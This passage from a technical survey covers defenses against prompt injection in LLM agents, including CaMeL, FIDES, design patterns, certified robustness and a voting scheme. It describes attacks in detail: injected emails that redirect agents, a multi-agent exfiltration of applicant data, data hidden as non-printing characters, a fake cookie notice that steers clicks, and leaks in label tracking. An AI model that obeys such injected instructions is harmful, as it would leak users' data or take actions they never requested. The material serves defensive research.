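Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarize the latest email and send the summary to Dana. The first model, called the privileged model, sees the request but not the email. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

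```
email = read_latest_email()
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarize this email", email)
send_email("dana@company.example", summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The first line stores the 460-token email in a variable that the privileged model never reads. In the second line, a quarantined model with no tools reads the email and returns text. If that model obeys the payload, it can return a misleading summary, but the interpreter only stores the text. No line of the program forwards invoices, and nothing in the email can add such a line.

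*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls must follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The plan may contain branches, and untrusted data may determine which branch runs but cannot add new ones.

An attacker can still influence the values in a fixed plan. If the user asks the assistant to send the summary to "the address in the email", the attacker chooses the recipient. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and the interpreter tracks which values each new one depends on. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the arguments and their labels. A policy could reject any recipient that came from an untrusted email. Dana's address came from the user,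 so it would pass.

### CaMeL's results and later tests

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. They also report that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, and that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defense, reran CaMeL on the same benchmark. Again, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed the user's task in only 31% of the attacked runs. Without attacks, it completed 29 of 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Much of the gap between 77% and 31% may come from the choice of model and from the adapter that connected CaMeL to the benchmark. CaMeL depends heavily on its planner, which must write a correct program before seeing any data.

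Enforcing policies can also make a system less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that policy checks halve CaMeL's usefulness on banking tasks, and it identifies two leaks in CaMeL's label tracking. In the first, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the variable keeps its public label even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. The second leak comes from a loop outside the interpreter that retries failed plans. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. Both leaks require a program with a particular structure, which an attacker cannot create through an email alone, so they are probably harder to exploit than an ordinary injection.

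CaMeL has no theorem that rules out such leaks. *The LLMbda Calculus* provides one for a small programming language, with proofs checked by the proof assistant Lean. An agent written in that language was about as useful on the banking tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks. Two of 1,296 attacks on the agent succeeded, both because the plan declared untrusted data trustworthy, which the language permits.

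Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's plans before they run. Their extension converts the program into a diagram of its possible steps, and a standard verification tool tests every path against rules such as

$$\text{always}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \text{neither the recipient nor the amount is untrusted}\big).$$

If a path breaks a rule, the tool returns that path and the privileged model revises the plan. This avoids running a plan that a policy would block at its last step. The rules can also cover a whole task, for instance by requiring an agent to eventually close every ticket it opens. The diagram simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

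Two other 2026 studies applied CaMeL to harder settings. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested it on agents that click and type on a screen. These agents normally look at the screen before every step, but CaMeL's privileged model isn't allowed to see it, so the plan has to anticipate what might appear. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest models.

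Peters-Gill and colleagues studied agents that delegate work to other agents. In their example, the user wants a summary of job applicants sent to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, which contains an injected instruction, and a second agent puts the resulting summary into its request to a third. The third agent treats that request as its user's instructions, so its privileged model reads the injected instruction and adds a line that emails the applicants' details to the attacker. All three agents ran CaMeL, and each followed its own plan correctly.

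Their remedy sends trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0% with the new protocol. The drop from 0.2% to 0% is small, but the hand-built attack is stronger evidence that the gap is real.

### FIDES and its labels

Information-flow control labels data and restricts where it may go. FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses this technique without requiring a complete plan at the start, so the model still chooses one action at a time, as in an ordinary agent. FIDES hides risky data from the model.

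Each value has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing who may read it. Combining values combines their labels. If the user and Dana may read one email, and the user and Lee may read another, only the user may read a summary of both. If either email is untrusted, so is the summary.

When a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool or have a quarantined model process the contents. It can also open the variable, but this makes the conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions.

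Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, now an old model. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without an attack.

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data restores some of the usefulness lost to the policy, except on travel tasks, where the policy seldom interferes and GPT-4o handled variables badly. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Better models should make fewer errors with variables, but they cannot complete tasks that the policy forbids.

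Without a policy, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the policy, none succeeded after Costa and colleagues removed cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged, including attacks that changed text without changing the agent's actions or leaking confidential data.

The theorem behind FIDES covers secrets that the agent copies into a message or another public place, but not what an attacker can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent writes to a supplier only when the account balance is high, the supplier can infer from any message that the balance is high, even if the text never mentions it. Costa and colleagues accepted this leak because a stricter rule would forbid nearly every outgoing message after the agent had read anything private.

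### Design patterns for agents

A designer can get similar guarantees from simpler systems by giving up the general-purpose assistant. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that restrict agents on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

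| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through documents, which the model does not read |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | The contents of those calls, such as the body of a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer for the attacker's own document |
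| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted values only by name | The values themselves |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | The values, and which existing branch runs |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The choice of action, if the attack is in the prompt |

In one case study, a user asks an email assistant to reply with whatever information the sender wants. The assistant can follow a fixed plan of searching the mailbox and then sending one reply. If the sender is the attacker, a payload can make the assistant look for additional confidential material and hide it in the reply as non-printing characters. The sequence of actions still matches the user's request, and a user who checks the draft before it is sent may see nothing wrong.

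### What these guarantees leave open

A monitor restricts actions, so it does not ensure that a summary is true. Narisetty and colleagues list misleading text among the harms that CaMeL explicitly does not try to prevent.

An attacker can also steer the agent toward the wrong permitted action, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan already includes a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. CaMeL's usual policies offer little protection because the same click can close a notice or open a malicious page, depending on what is on the screen.

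Tasks whose plan depends on the document remain difficult. The usual response is to ask the user to approve each action, but users tire of approving them, and attackers can write requests that look routine.

Approval also has to be specific. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, but the system records only that the assistant may send one message. An injected instruction makes the assistant send her private data instead, which uses up the permission, so the monitor blocks the reply she approved. Limiting the permission to the exact text she approved prevents this, although someone who can measure the timing of messages may still learn whether the private data matched the approved reply.

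Finally, the guarantee depends on how well people write the policy and assign the labels. If a user pastes an attacker's text into a request, the system treats that text as trusted. Dongol shows that a rule that revokes the assistant's permission to send mail after it has read an untrusted email leaves a gap in which an injected message can go out, so the revocation has to come before the first untrusted read.

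Letting a language model write the policy, as in Progent, another system that checks tool calls, brings back some of the original problem. When Narisetty and colleagues, who develop agent-security tools, tested Progent with a small open-weight model, the attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. An attack designed to mislead the policy-writing model succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but they tried just one template and suspect that its disguise also made it less persuasive to the agent. They warn that most systems of this kind have been tested only against fixed attacks, the same weakness in testing that made the defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* look strong.

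### How the two kinds of guarantee compare

A model-level certificate covers how a model or detector behaves, while a system-level guarantee covers what the surrounding software permits. The table separates certificates measured in tokens from those measured in documents because they differ from each other as much as they differ from system-level guarantees.

| | Token-budget certificates | Document voting | System-level guarantees |
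|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may do | Change a few tokens | Write a minority of the documents | Write any untrusted text, but not the request, the policy or the labels |
| What the guarantee protects | A label or score | A combined answer | Which actions run and where data goes |
| Payload length | Mostly under ten tokens | Any | Any |
| Usefulness without an attack | CERT-ED: 0.2–5.2 points less accurate than without smoothing | RobustRAG with Mistral-7B on recent news: 62–71% accurate, compared with 69% | FIDES with GPT-4o: 41–59% of tasks, compared with 70–99% for an ordinary agent without a policy |
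| Computing cost | Thousands to a million model runs per input | RobustRAG: 1.16–3.65 times the usual time | CaMeL: about 2.8 times the tokens |

The usefulness figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For the forwarded invoices, though, a rule against sending mail during a summary is clearly more useful than a deletion certificate. The rule leaves the assistant the whole email, while a certificate covering the 60-token payload leaves it fewer than five of the sender's 400 tokens.

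System-level guarantees lose this advantage when the harm is a wrong judgment about the text. A monitor can ensure that a spam filter outputs only "spam" or "not spam", but it cannot ensure that the label is correct. CERT-ED can prove that the label stays the same when a spammer adds a short instruction to a message, which no policy on tool calls can do.

A smoothing certificate usually has a small chance of being wrong, such as 1%, because it is estimated from a sample of noisy copies. A monitor has no sampling error, but a missing label or a badly written rule can void its guarantee without anyone noticing.

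### The dispute over research value

Researchers disagree about whether model-level certificates deserve more work. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certification ends the cycle in which each new attack breaks the latest defense, and that robustness to small changes is a minimal requirement for safety-critical systems. The paper concerns bounded numerical changes, such as small changes to the pixels of an image. Its first argument also applies to text, since a valid proof holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. The second applies less well, because changing one word in an email can change the right response.

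Delattre and colleagues point out that many existing defenses against prompt injection weaken under adaptive attacks or lack formal guarantees, and they conclude that the field needs defenses with provable guarantees. Their certificate covers simultaneous changes to an image and the text beside it, so it supports that general aim better than it addresses instructions hidden in documents.

To certify a defense, researchers must also state their assumptions precisely enough for others to test. Because Robey and colleagues wrote down the condition behind SmoothLLM's guarantee, Kumarappan and Mehrotra could measure it and show that real attacks do not meet it. Researchers who report only a detector's low attack success rate give critics no such assumption to test.

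Another argument for model-level certificates is that they can cover decisions that depend on reading the text, such as spam labeling and tool choice. *CAGE* (2026) describes ToolCert, a 2025 method by Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh that gives certified lower bounds on how often an agent selects the right tool when an attacker has written some of the tool descriptions. A monitor that permits both the genuine tool and the attacker's imitation cannot provide such a bound.

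*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that attacks on language models are hard to bound and that their goals often lack a formal definition, leaving "little hope" for principled defenses. The small certified budgets for text support this objection. It is weaker where a natural limit exists, such as the number of documents an attacker controls. System-level guarantees avoid it by defining the forbidden action instead of the attack.

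Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that people misunderstand the word "certified". They accept that certificates do not depend on the method of attack, but object that a certificate does not show whether the verdict is correct or whether an attacker has already altered the input. A deployer who hears "guaranteed" may drop other protections, and they warn that the result may be "security theater". They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, so only trusted people should have access to them.

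The main point is correct, and it is especially serious for prompt injection, where a certificate around a received email may certify the verdict the attacker wanted. The certificate is still informative if its radius includes the clean email, but nobody can guarantee that an attacker added only six words.

System-level guarantees can also create overconfidence. Peters-Gill and colleagues' example shows that installing CaMeL on each of a company's agents can still leave the whole system insecure, though the company might reasonably assume it was secure.

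Certificates therefore seem most worth pursuing for decisions that require reading, under a budget that an attacker cannot easily exceed. Software can help create such a budget.

### Combining a monitor with a vote

Suppose a user tells an assistant to check colleagues' emails to see whether Friday's retreat is still on, then accept or decline the calendar invitation. If the emails don't settle it, the assistant should ask the user. A hypothetical system for this task combines three published ideas. Costa and colleagues let a quarantined model choose from a fixed list of actions, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest combining separate answers in a way that resists tampering, and RobustRAG supplies the voting method.

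The software first restricts the assistant to three actions: accepting this invitation, declining it, or showing the user a fixed question that contains no text from the emails. Whatever the emails say, and however many of them are malicious, the assistant cannot forward an invoice or answer a different invitation.

This still lets one malicious email cause the wrong choice among the three. To prevent that, the software takes only the latest email about the retreat from each of nine colleagues' accounts. A quarantined model reads each email separately and must answer "on", "off" or "unclear". The software treats any other output as "unclear".

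Let $L$ be the number of "on" votes minus the number of "off" votes if nobody attacks, and $L'$ the same difference in the votes the software receives. An attacker who controls $k'$ accounts can at worst turn that many votes from one side to the other, and each such change moves the difference by two. Hence

$$|L'-L|\le 2k'.$$

The software accepts if $L'>2k'$, declines if $L'<-2k'$, and otherwise asks. Acceptance implies that $L\ge L'-2k'>0$, so an attacker cannot make the assistant accept unless the unattacked emails favored "on". The same argument covers declining. If $|L|>4k'$, the attacker cannot force the assistant to ask either.

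With one malicious account, the software needs a lead of at least three votes to act.

| Votes without an attack (on–off–unclear) | Action without an attack | What one malicious email can change it to |
|---|---|---|
| 7–1–1 | Accept | Nothing else |
| 5–2–2 | Accept | Ask |
| 5–4–0 | Ask | Accept |
| 4–4–1 | Ask | Nothing else |

Under a simple majority vote, one malicious email could turn the 5–4 result into 4–5 and make the assistant decline. The stricter rule prevents this but leads to more questions. With two malicious accounts, the software needs a lead of five, and only a unanimous vote guarantees that the attacker cannot force a question.

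The certificate holds for payloads of any length and needs only nine short model runs. If the model's answers are partly random, the comparison assumes the same random draws for the emails the attacker did not touch. The budget is realistic because the software counts sender accounts instead of messages, so an attacker gains nothing by sending 50 emails from one account. This requires knowing who sent each email, and Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses.

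The vote guarantees a stable answer but not a true one, so if most colleagues have heard a false rumor, the assistant will act on it. Quoted text is a more technical danger, because an honest colleague's reply to a malicious email may include the payload. In a long thread, all nine emails might contain it. The software would have to remove quoted passages before the vote, or count every email that contains one as the attacker's.

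*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) addresses this problem of shared sources for actions such as paying an invoice. Its certificate covers an action assembled from several documents when an attacker has corrupted some of them, and it accounts for documents that share an origin. In tests, a realistic injection succeeded against four of five current models, and an agent without the certificate then carried out the fraudulent action in most attacks. The certified version allowed no unsafe action and recovered the correct value where enough independent sources agreed. The study also examined 70,966 entities on sanctions lists and the origins of 450 software packages to learn how often real data meet that condition.
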